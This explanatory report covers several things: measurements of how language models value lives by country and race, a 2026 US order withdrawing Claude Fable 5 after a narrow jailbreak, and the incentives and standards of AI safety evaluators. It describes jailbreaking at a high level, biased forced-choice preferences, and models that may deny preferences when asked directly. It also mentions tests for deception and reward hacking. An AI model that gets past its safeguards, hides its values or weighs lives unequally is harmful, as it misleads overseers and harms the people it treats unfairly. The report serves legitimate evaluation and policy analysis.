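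In each question, the model saw two outcomes, such as receiving some money or a number of people from a certain country being saved from an illness. It had to reply with only "A" or "B". The researchers repeated the questions with the options swapped, because models often favour whichever comes first. They then gave each outcome an average utility μ, a number for how strongly the model favours it, and a variance σ², which allows for inconsistent answers. They chose the values that best fitted this formula:

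P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. If two outcomes have the same average utility, the model should choose each half the time.

To get an exchange rate, the researchers fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

N is the number of people, a measures how much the model responds to larger numbers, and b is the country's starting level. The exchange rate is the number of American lives with the same utility as one Japanese life. If a is the same for both countries, that number is

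exp((b for Japan − b for the United States) / a)

The exponential makes the ratio very sensitive to a. Suppose the gap between the countries gives a ratio of 10. If the model responded half as strongly to the number of people, the same gap would give a ratio of 100. A very high ratio can therefore mean that a model strongly favours one country, or that it responds only weakly to the number of people.

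The choices behind the ratios were not random. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triplets formed a loop, in which the model preferred x to y, y to z, and z to x. Mazeika and colleagues noted that a model might deny any such preference if asked directly, which they considered a reason to measure values indirectly.

*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) attributed GPT-4o's hierarchy of countries to the format of the questions. On a four-point scale, the model had to favour one country in each pair, and a hierarchy appeared. On a five-point scale with a neutral middle option, it chose "No preference" for every pair of the same countries.

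This result shows that GPT-4o does not favour Japanese lives whenever the subject comes up, as the simplest reading of the headline number would suggest, but the model may still be biased. Developers train chatbots to avoid offensive comparisons, so a model might choose a neutral option whenever there is one and still favour one group when it has to rank patients or job applicants. A test that resembles the intended use is therefore more useful to a buyer.

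GPT-4o's preference for the neutral option is common. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" in tests of their stated preferences, and they did so between 48 and 100 percent of the time, depending on the model. "Depends" is often a sensible reply to a moral dilemma, but a forced-choice test records a preference instead.

Later work confirmed that forced choices are consistent. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted rankings for seven newer models and used them to predict held-out choices. The predictions were right 94.4 percent of the time on average, and 93.4 percent for questions about countries. However, the paper reports a gap between these preferences and the models' behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues had found a closer link. When the largest models they tested answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire,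 the models named their highest-ranked option more than 60 percent of the time. Many answers still did not match the ranking, and choosing a painting is very different from allocating medical care.

### A blogger's replication and its new headline

In October 2025 a blogger who writes as Arctotherium ran the published code on newer models. Arctotherium (2025), in *LLM Exchange Rates Updated*, is also a source of the widely repeated figure that GPT-4o values Nigerian lives at about 20 times American ones, which he read from a chart in the original paper. He checked whether GPT-4o's pattern across countries was common and found that it was not, because the results varied widely between models:

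| Model | Wording of the outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Saved from terminal illness | Closest to GPT-4o, with Nigerians highest |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Saved from terminal illness | Nigerians only 33% above the French, who came last |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Saved from terminal illness | Fairly equal, with Americans highest |
| GPT-5 | Deaths | Almost equal |
| GPT-5 Nano | Deaths | Pakistanis almost 50 times Americans |

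GPT-5 Nano also appeared to prefer more Chinese deaths to fewer. Confused answers from a small model are a more likely explanation than real hostility, and the same doubt applies to the model's other ratios.

The results by race were more consistent. Most models valued saving white people less than saving others, and GPT-5 valued it one-twentieth as much. Only Grok 4 Fast treated races and sexes about equally. The wording of the question still changed the size of the effect and sometimes the order of the groups. Gemini 2.5 Flash resembled GPT-5 when asked about terminal illness, but valued white people about half as much as others when asked about years of healthy life. When asked about deaths, it ranked Middle Easterners below white people, though Arctotherium warned that many of those answers were unusable. He also ran the models without step-by-step reasoning, because using it would have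 cost about 100 times as much. An agency using a reasoning model might get different answers.

Arctotherium recommended that large organisations that buy models, such as the US Department of Defense, test them in this way and require them to meet certain standards. No known department document adopts the idea.

On October 24 the online magazine Pirate Wires republished Arctotherium's article as "AI: White Lives Don't Matter", and it reached many more readers under that title. The magazine claimed in its summary that most of the models "massively prefer" that suffering fall on white men and agents of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, rather than on other people. The models had made forced choices about outcomes such as curing an illness, but the new headline left out both the forced choices and the variation between countries. In November, Pirate Wires published a follow-up by Arctotherium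 (2025) on political affiliation, with a summary of the earlier findings that again left out the forced choices.

The claim did reach at least one person close to federal policy. Rude Vulture, an obscure website, reported that David Sacks, an investor and White House AI adviser, had cited the original study and said that almost all the models, "except for maybe Grok", saw white people as less valuable. The article is undated, but it mentions tests of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, so Sacks probably made the remark after the president signed an order on ideological bias in July.

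In early 2026 Musk, whose company competes with Anthropic for government contracts, called Anthropic's models "misanthropic and evil", according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk slams Anthropic AI models as 'misanthropic and evil'*. The accusation is similar in theme to the study, but nothing links the two. The Center for AI Safety, where several of the study's authors worked, has since opened a public dashboard that applies the method to newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. It ranks countries and companies and gives separate scores for differently worded questions, so readers can see how much the wording affects the scores.

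### Whether US purchasing rules cite the study

The executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, issued on July 23, 2025, cites no study or benchmark, although the study's findings had been available for five months. Its text in the Federal Register (2025) relies instead on three incidents involving unnamed models. One model changed the race or sex of historical figures such as the Founding Fathers in its images. Another refused to create images celebrating the achievements of white people, but did so for other races. A third replied that a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

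The third example, like the study, weighs lives against another value, but it is a single answer, not a measured exchange rate. The study was available and shares the order's theme, but there is no documentary evidence of a closer connection. The order tells agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It sets no pass mark, but vendors may meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing documents such as their evaluations, so a bias score could help a company sell its model.

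On December 11, OMB turned this into purchasing guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which does not cite the study either. The guidance requires agencies to ask every vendor for a model, system or data card, which often includes benchmark scores. Agencies that want more assurance can also ask for bias test results and for scores on honesty, accuracy or helpfulness.

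A federal purchase could most clearly turn on a score under an OMB footnote that lets agencies use vendors' disclosures to compare offers, provided that the solicitation lists them among its evaluation factors. A losing bidder's file could then show that a rival won on its bias score, though no known award record shows this. OMB doesn't name any benchmark, and the scores it mentions come from vendors' own evaluations. If one vendor submitted results from a forced-choice test and another from a test with a neutral option, the agency would have no fair way to compare them.

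GSA has moved towards running its own tests. In early 2026 it published a draft contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), and revised it in June after comments from industry. According to the law firm Jenner & Block, the June draft would let the government test a contractor's model at any time, without notice and with its own benchmarks. The government would have to reveal its methods only if it penalised the contractor for biased AI. That secrecy would prevent contractors from checking in advance whether the test is sound.

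Contracting officers have been able to use the latest version of the clause since the autumn. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that this version drops most references to "unbiased AI principles". Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The government keeps the right to run automated assessments of bias, truthfulness, safety and other qualities of its choosing, and may suspend a model at any time. The June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed the problem.

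The clause also requires contractors to report, within seven days, any material change that increases bias or weakens a model's safeguards. A developer that updates its model every few weeks would need to run the same tests before and after each update to know whether it had to file a report.

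## A comparison case: the June 2026 government order on Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, an unpublished safety finding led to the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5, a leading AI model, from all its users for 18 days. This was the same model that was the subject of the unsupported claim about lying 96 percent of the time. Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, and the company told officials about it privately. Press accounts of the finding mention no attack success rate or ranking.

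Anthropic had introduced its Mythos model in April and limited it to selected companies, because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In June it released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted partners, and Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, went to the public. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and press reports give these dates:

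| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2 | President Trump signs an executive order on voluntary government review of advanced models |
| June 9 | Anthropic launches Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| June 11 | Amazon's chief executive tells officials about the jailbreak |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic shuts them off for everyone |
| June 26 | The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
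| June 30 | The Commerce Department lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns to the public |

The order applied only to foreigners, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it disabled both Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 worldwide. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model (one of the most capable available).

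### How the jailbreak reached officials

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account, based on conversations with more than half a dozen people involved. Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak first. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call on an unrelated subject. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos, and the two spoke that day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the most advanced models, including those from other developers.

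At least five other companies reinforced the warning in calls to senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The calls would be strong evidence if each company had found a problem independently, but if they were passing on Amazon's result, officials had only one finding. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround, but not whether they had worked separately.

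It is also unclear who started the testing. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. If so, Amazon was acting more like an outside evaluator than a whistleblower. Amazon would not discuss the details. Its investment of at least $13 billion in Anthropic gave it a financial reason not to exaggerate.

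An administration official confirmed that the finding mattered, telling Axios that the Commerce Department acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos. Two other facts suggest that the finding changed the outcome. Anthropic had notified the government several times about the planned release, and officials had not objected. The department also lifted the controls after Anthropic blocked the technique.

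But officials had other reasons to act. According to Herrera and Nolan, the Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls before Fable's launch. Anthropic had damaged officials' trust by adding about 50 organisations to an approved list of Mythos users, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of links to China. The administration was also fighting Anthropic in court over the military's use of its models. Amazon's finding probably determined when the order came, but it is much harder to judge whether the government would have restricted the models later without it.

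### What the press did before and after the order

No news story about the jailbreak appears to have preceded the order. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) broke the news on June 12, after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic his letter. By the next day, The Information had reported Jassy's contact with the White House, and the Wall Street Journal had identified Amazon's researchers as the source, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026). A safety finding can therefore have a large effect without publicity if it reaches someone with the power to act on it.

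The model's reputation owed a lot to publicity, much of it from Anthropic. The company had argued in April that Mythos was too dangerous to release broadly. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* traces the executive order of June 2 to that announcement. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who thought the company had brought the order on itself. He wrote that if you "describe your product as a munition in every press release", a government will eventually believe you.

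That is a little unfair, since Anthropic's warnings were about Mythos without Fable's safeguards. But those warnings help explain why a jailbreak of this model alarmed officials when jailbreaks of other models had not. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, used the company's reputation for caution to criticize it. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) quotes a post in which he wrote that Anthropic had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety".

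After the order, the public learned most of what it knew about the government's reasons from news reports, which often relied on unnamed people on one side or the other. Some of these reports broadened the finding. Amazon had tested Fable, but the official who spoke to Axios referred to a jailbreak of Mythos. Fox Business wrote that the workaround had unlocked the "full cyber abilities" of the more advanced model, a claim Anthropic flatly disputed.

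### The government's concern and Anthropic's reply

Lutnick cited national security in his letter but gave no specifics. Sacks said on X that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. The government feared that hacking abilities would reach "people who shouldn’t have them", according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences.

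Albergotti reported another motive, a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. His source did not explain how the White House had learned of this, and Anthropic said that officials had never raised it in their conversations about the jailbreak.

The order's terms fit a concern about foreign access better than one about the jailbreak. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, the order would not have stopped an American criminal from using the same jailbreak. The order also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass and was available only to trusted partners. But officials may have used export controls only because they could impose them within hours.

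Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It had seen a demonstration in which the jailbreak helped identify a few minor software flaws that were already known. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. The company called the jailbreak narrow, as opposed to a "universal" one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak.

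The two sides also disagreed about how Anthropic had responded. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours on Friday trying to persuade the company to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government had called at 1 p.m. with a 90-minute deadline and no details of the threat.

Anthropic published a fuller comparison on June 30, in which Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the flaws described in Amazon's report. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which Anthropic had not mentioned in its first statement. Every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model.

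Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but the result had some outside support. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. According to Newstex's *Anthropic's Mythos ban exposes AI regulation's fault lines*, more than 100 experts signed an open letter arguing that Mythos-class models are not uniquely good at finding flaws. Still, Anthropic had given Moussouris the report. Anthropic's comparison also covered only the examples in that report, and Amazon's researchers may not have found everything the jailbreak could unlock.

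### From one bypass to a judgement about the model

Amazon's finding established that Fable's safeguards had at least one gap. The order depended on the further inference that this gap made the whole model too dangerous for foreigners to use.

A narrow jailbreak is weak evidence for that conclusion because testers can find one in almost any model. Suppose that officials had put the chance that Fable's safeguards were weak at 20 percent. Suppose also that testers always find a narrow jailbreak when safeguards are weak, and find one 95 percent of the time when they are strong. By Bayes' rule, the finding should have changed the officials' estimate to

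(0.20 × 1) / (0.20 × 1 + 0.80 × 0.95) ≈ 0.21

They would have learned almost nothing. A universal jailbreak would be much stronger evidence. If testers found one in half of weak systems and 2 percent of strong ones, the same calculation would raise the estimated chance that the system is weak from 20 to 86 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why the argument over the word "narrow" mattered so much. Amazon also had its result within two days of the launch, which supports the government's case because weak safeguards usually fail sooner.

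The government published no test of rival models. An official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they fell below the bar set by Mythos. This compares the models' capabilities, not the strength of their safeguards. It is a reasonable basis for extra caution, since a gap in a more capable model's safeguards could expose more. But officials would also need to know what Fable had revealed. If it revealed only what Haiku 4.5 gives any user, Amazon had not shown that Fable added any danger.

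### The case for acting on one finding

Officials could accept all of this and still defend the order. The full review comparing models took two weeks, and they did not have that long. Fable was already available to hundreds of millions of people, and a jailbreak can spread online within hours. Anthropic could and did switch the model back on, but nobody can undo a successful attack on a bank or a power grid. Officials may also have had secret evidence, for example of the reported Chinese access. Anthropic itself believes the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

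The argument can be written as a simple test. A pause is worthwhile if

reduction in the chance of an attack × harm from the attack > cost of the pause

If an attack would cost $50 billion and the pause $500 million, the pause only has to reduce the chance of an attack by one percentage point to break even, so officials can justify it without thinking an attack is likely.

The first term is the weak point because, if attackers can get the same help from GPT-5.5, withdrawing Fable barely reduces the chance of an attack, however severe that attack would be. Withdrawal also deprives security teams of a tool for finding flaws in their own systems. Nolan cites a warning from Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that developers might become less open with the government about their models as a result. The emergency argument therefore justifies a short pause better than an 18-day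 one. Officials could have asked for a quick comparison with a few rival models in the first days, when Anthropic was already offering the results of its own comparison.

### The senators' letter and the unpublished framework

On June 18, a bipartisan group of House members asked why the government had imposed the restrictions and whether rival companies should expect the same (Duncan, 2026, *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions*). Five Democratic senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly, followed with a longer letter on August 3 (Office of Sen. Schiff, 2026). They accepted that the administration might have been responding to real security concerns. Kelly had said on television in June that he agreed with the administration, according to the law firm Steptoe. But the senators complained that companies and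 allies could not predict when they might lose access to a model.

The sixth of the senators' nine questions was directly about the inference. They asked how officials would "distinguish between isolated jailbreaks, remediable vulnerabilities, and capabilities that create unacceptable risk" and treat developers with comparable models consistently. They also asked whether independent experts could take part in the testing and how a company could challenge a decision. They requested an unclassified answer within 30 days. No public reply is known.

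By then the administration had finished the review framework that the June 2 order required, but it kept the document private. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that officials went through a draft with Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and other companies on August 4. Taking part is voluntary. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that, under the order, agencies use classified benchmarks to decide which models are capable enough to qualify for review. Outsiders therefore won't be able to check the scores. A threshold for hacking ability also wouldn't show how serious a particular jailbreak is, which is what the senators wanted to know.

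The order on Fable may have made it harder for AI companies to refuse the voluntary system. On June 26 OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it didn't fully launch the model until July 9. The Center for American Progress calls the result a licensing system in all but name, although it concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. OpenAI had its own reasons to stay on good terms with the government, so its cooperation doesn't prove that the threat of a similar order was decisive.

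The most direct public attempt to answer the sixth question is a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which Anthropic began drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It has four criteria: how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on the first two. Amazon's researchers might have scored it differently, and the scale would be more useful to governments if someone other than the model's developer assigned the scores.

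## Incentives for the authors of benchmarks

Developers and outside evaluators both have interests that could affect how they score a jailbreak's severity. Developers have a product to defend, which makes outside evaluators the obvious choice. But some evaluators sell protection against the faults they find and so have a reason to make models look dangerous, while others need developers' money or access and so have a reason to score them leniently. A reader therefore can't tell from an evaluator's interests whether its scores are wrong, or in which direction.

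### What attention brings

For a company that sells testing or security software, a widely reported score is free advertising. Attention can also bring access and influence. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a project inside OpenAI. The same web page promotes Apollo's product Watcher and links to an account of the Apollo chief executive's appearance in the US Senate. Sales, access and influence can each help with the others, since a firm that has worked inside OpenAI can win customers more easily and is more likely to get an invitation from legislators.

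Nonprofits need grants, and Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support for evaluators unpredictable and insufficient. A group unsure of its next grant has good reason to show that the public noticed its last project. University researchers gain citations. Dave and colleagues write that lasting benchmarks define what counts as progress and set a direction for later research. They also cite studies showing that researchers tend to settle on a few standard datasets, so a benchmark that catches on early may have a large advantage.

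The market for AI evaluations may soon grow. California and dozens of countries want to make AI audits mandatory, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). If they pass such laws, evaluators that officials already know of will be well placed to get the work.

### Which results get attention

A reporter can use "failed every test" without explaining the scale, while "failed 48 percent of tests" means little until readers know how other models did. A named model also makes a better story than an anonymous one, because readers may be using it, so evaluators that withhold names, as MLCommons did, are at a disadvantage in getting coverage. A range of scores from five different scorers doesn't fit in a headline the way a single percentage does.

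Evaluators also have an incentive to publish in the week of a launch, when reporters are already writing about the model and can compare an outside score with the developer's own claims. Two months later, a newer model may have replaced it. Gray Swan runs each new release on its benchmarks, which suits this schedule. Publishing quickly leaves the evaluator less time to write prompts, check the scorer's mistakes and ask the developer for a response.

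This account of what attracts coverage is based mostly on reasoning about how news works. In research on health news, exaggerated press releases did not reliably get more coverage, so evaluators who overstate their results may gain less than they expect.

### How selection exaggerates honest results

Coverage can exaggerate even if no evaluator does. Suppose that 20 groups each run 50 independent trials on models that all have a true failure rate of 50 percent. Most groups will report something near 50, but luck will push some higher and some lower. If the press covers only the highest result, that result will average about 63 percent. An approximate formula for it is

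expected highest rate ≈ p + c × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the true rate, n is the number of trials per group, and c depends on the number of groups. For 20 groups c is about 1.87, which gives 0.50 + 1.87 × 0.071 ≈ 0.63. All 20 groups reported their results accurately, and the reporter copied the winning number correctly, but readers still get a figure that is 13 points too high.

The exaggeration grows with the number of groups and shrinks with the number of trials:

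| Trials per group | Highest of 5 groups | Highest of 20 groups | Highest of 100 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 63% | 71% | 77% |
| 50 | 58% | 63% | 68% |
| 500 | 53% | 54% | 56% |

Small tests are therefore more likely to produce a striking score. If ten groups each run 20 trials and ten others each run 500, the highest score will nearly always come from one of the small tests, and reporters who look for extremes will tend to ignore the larger, more reliable ones.

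The effect doesn't require 20 separate groups either. One firm could test 20 equally safe models, each with a true failure rate of 50 percent, in 50 trials each and rank them. The model in last place would fail about 63 percent of the time and the one in first place about 37 percent, a gap of 26 points due to chance. If the firm repeated the test, it would expect both to fail about 50 percent of the time, so the model that had ranked last would seem to have improved.

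Real evaluators also choose different scorers, which adds to the spread. In Khan and Hadfield-Menell's experiment, swapping scorers typically moved a model's unsafe rate by 15.5 percentage points, about twice the 7.1 points of sampling error in 50 trials. If each of the 20 groups picked its own scorer and the two sources of variation were independent, the highest result would average roughly 82 percent. But groups that use the same public prompts and scorer will get similar results, which leaves less variation for the press to select from.

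Selection cannot explain the most extreme scores, such as DeepSeek R1's failure on all 50 trials. A model with a true failure rate of 50 percent would fail all 50 only about once in a thousand trillion runs of the test. Selection matters more for mid-range scores, where a model that looks unusually bad may just be the one that the press noticed.

### Sellers of protection and the developers who pay

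Cisco sells security software for AI, as do several other firms that reported on R1 in early 2025. Customers who read that a chatbot has no defences may decide to buy such software. This commercial interest was a reason to check Cisco's result, which the US government's later evaluation largely supported. An interest in sales might also explain why Cisco's post made R1 look more unusual than it was, but hurried writing would explain that equally well.

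Gray Swan's potential customers include both the developers it ranks and the companies that use their models. Its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and has chaired the board's safety committee. However, OpenAI's models did not come first on every benchmark, and nothing suggests that anyone adjusted a score. Whitehead calls the tracker "independent", which can only mean that the developers do not run it. Gray Swan publishes an independence policy and a change log, and provides a way to report errors.

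According to that log, Gray Swan added a prompt injection result on December 2 for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, labeled "Gray Swan Cygnet". Gray Swan has used the name Cygnet for its own attack-resistant models, so this may be a protected version of the model that did worst on the same benchmark. If so, the firm is scoring its own product on a test it wrote. Buyers might well want to see that result, but they would need to know who made the product.

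Developers also pay evaluators directly. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) states that the company offers all its outside assessors compensation, in money or free use of its models, and that some decline it. OpenAI never makes payment depend on the result, but an evaluator that hopes for another contract may still prefer not to embarrass the client.

Developers' money also supports research on how evaluators should work. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) drew on 39 experts to study how outsiders could safely examine advanced models. Their think tank, the Royal United Services Institute, discloses at the front of the paper that Google supported the project and that the views are not necessarily Google's, so readers can take the connection into account.

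The best-known failure to disclose such a connection involved a capability benchmark. Epoch AI, a research group, built the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath with funding from OpenAI, but the public did not learn this until December 2024, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25 percent. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, though Epoch said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them. Epoch admitted it should have been more open. In April 2025 it tested the released version of o3 and published a score of about 10 percent. Differences in the model version and settings could explain the gap, but Epoch was clearly willing to publish a score its funder would not have chosen.

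Tech Policy Press proposes that developers pool their money in a common fund for assessments, with the first contributions coming through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. An evaluator would then depend less on any one company whose model it tests, but it would still depend on the industry, and a finding that embarrassed every developer could put the fund at risk.

### Forces that limit exaggeration

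An evaluator that exaggerates may lose its reputation. Whether that is enough depends on how likely anyone is to find out. Exaggeration pays if

gain from extra attention > chance of exposure × cost of exposure

If exposure would harm an evaluator ten times as much as the extra attention helps, exaggeration still benefits the evaluator on average whenever the chance of exposure is below 10 percent. Buyers can rarely expose an inaccurate score. Dave and colleagues compare AI capabilities to credence goods, the economic term for goods whose quality customers can't judge directly, and safety scores have the same problem. For example, a company that avoids a model because of its low score will never learn whether the score was right.

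Other researchers can find out by repeating the test, if the evaluator gives them enough information. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends disclosing enough for readers to judge a test's limits and, where feasible, for other evaluators to repeat it. This conflicts with keeping test items private so that developers can't train on them. A compromise would be to let a second evaluator run the private items under a confidentiality agreement.

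The developer has the strongest motive to find errors in an evaluation, so a right of reply is useful even to readers who distrust the company. A developer can point out that the evaluator tested an old version or mistook a refusal for compliance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) recommends giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors without letting them influence the conclusions. This separation is hard to maintain in practice. Under its 2025 terms, OpenAI reviewed and approved assessors' publications for accuracy as well as confidentiality, which gave it much more power than a right of reply would.

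A delay before publication can also protect the public. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix the problems assessors find before they publish them. Security researchers have long given software companies the same opportunity. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, want similar rules for AI, where researchers have no safe and reliable way to report a jailbreak to the developer. Under their proposal, an evaluator would lose some publicity because it could no longer publish a working attack on launch day. The rule would also bind Gleave's own organisation, FAR.AI, which publishes a jailbreak leaderboard.

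The strongest reason to accept imperfect outside tests is that the alternative is often to rely on the developer's own claims. Brundage and colleagues argue that letting companies evaluate themselves has a poor record in other industries. Even an evaluator with something to sell can find a fault that the developer missed or chose not to mention. OpenAI describes one case in which outside reviewers examined how it had estimated the worst misuse of its downloadable gpt-oss models. Their comments changed the final procedure, and OpenAI published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. OpenAI chose the example, but outsiders can check the reasons it published.

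### Standards for independent evaluators

Most of the new rules deal with pressure from developers. The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of outside evaluators that the nonprofit research lab Transluce founded and chairs. In December 2025 the Forum published AEF-1, which Transluce's *Governance* describes as a standard and checklist for independent evaluations. According to Dave and colleagues, AEF-1 covers access to models, payments that depend on results, and when evaluators should withdraw.

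The social scientist Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 leaves large gaps. One checklist question is whether staff "simultaneously work" for the developer or its direct competitors, so a person who left the company last month or is about to join it can truthfully answer no. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Bak-Coleman cites an assessment of Anthropic by the nonprofit evaluator METR, during which one of the evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic. The checklist still recorded no simultaneous employment, though METR disclosed the conflict in the disclosures section of its own report, which is Bak-Coleman's source.

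AEF-1 also forbids a developer from controlling the evaluator that tests it, but does not expressly forbid a competitor from doing so. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, is now assessing OpenAI, and OpenAI's competitor Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025. Under AEF-1, Goodfire would have to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. He calls such evaluations "clearly captured", which goes further than his evidence. He has found conflicts of interest that the rules fail to catch, but has not shown that any of them changed a result.

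AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatures, proposes stricter terms for evaluators who work inside AI companies. They would have no other significant business with the developer and accept no reward that depends on their findings. They would also be protected from retaliation, including lawsuits, and their funding would continue after an unflattering report. A firm that earned much of its income from selling tests to developers could not meet the condition on other business. The signatories include the heads of Transluce, FAR.AI and Artificial Analysis, who signed in a personal capacity. Their organisations could benefit from greater access, but the conditions would also limit what they could earn from the companies they examine.

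Brundage and colleagues proposed a broader system in January 2026, modelled partly on financial auditing. Auditors would have to disclose financial ties and wait for a set period before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard contracts would stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a separate body would audit the auditors. The paper defines four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice. At the highest, which is not yet feasible, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that might carry out such audits, including Transluce, Apollo and METR, so they too have an interest in the proposal.

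One of their recommendations is that an audit finding should state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when they no longer do. A jailbreak score could similarly carry a model version and an expiry date, which would help with old headlines as well.

### The agreements with embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators employee-level access, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first participants. Researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of the promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that it did not meet Altman's commitment, but welcomed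 the choice of evaluators and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest public terms, covering six weeks of work on OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception and reward hacking. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. The table compares these terms with the Forum's conditions and with what OpenAI offered outside assessors a year earlier.

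| Term | AI Evaluator Forum, September 2026 | OpenAI, November 2025 | Transluce, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | None that depends on findings | Offered to all, never dependent on results | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Access | Equal to that of highly privileged employees | Public or production-ready models by default, more where necessary | A handful of models, at least one of them internal |
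| Control of the report | Evaluator | OpenAI reviews and approves | Transluce, subject to redactions |
| What the developer may keep out | Specified sensitive material, for a limited time | Confidential information, including outputs of unreleased models | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results on internal-only models |

The new terms are better than the old ones. OpenAI's published contract excerpts from 2025 made the agreement itself confidential, so an assessor bound by them could not freely explain the limits on its work. Transluce may now report which requests for access OpenAI declined and whether redactions affected its conclusions. Apollo, which is sending six people for four months, has a similar right to explain its conditions and limitations publicly.

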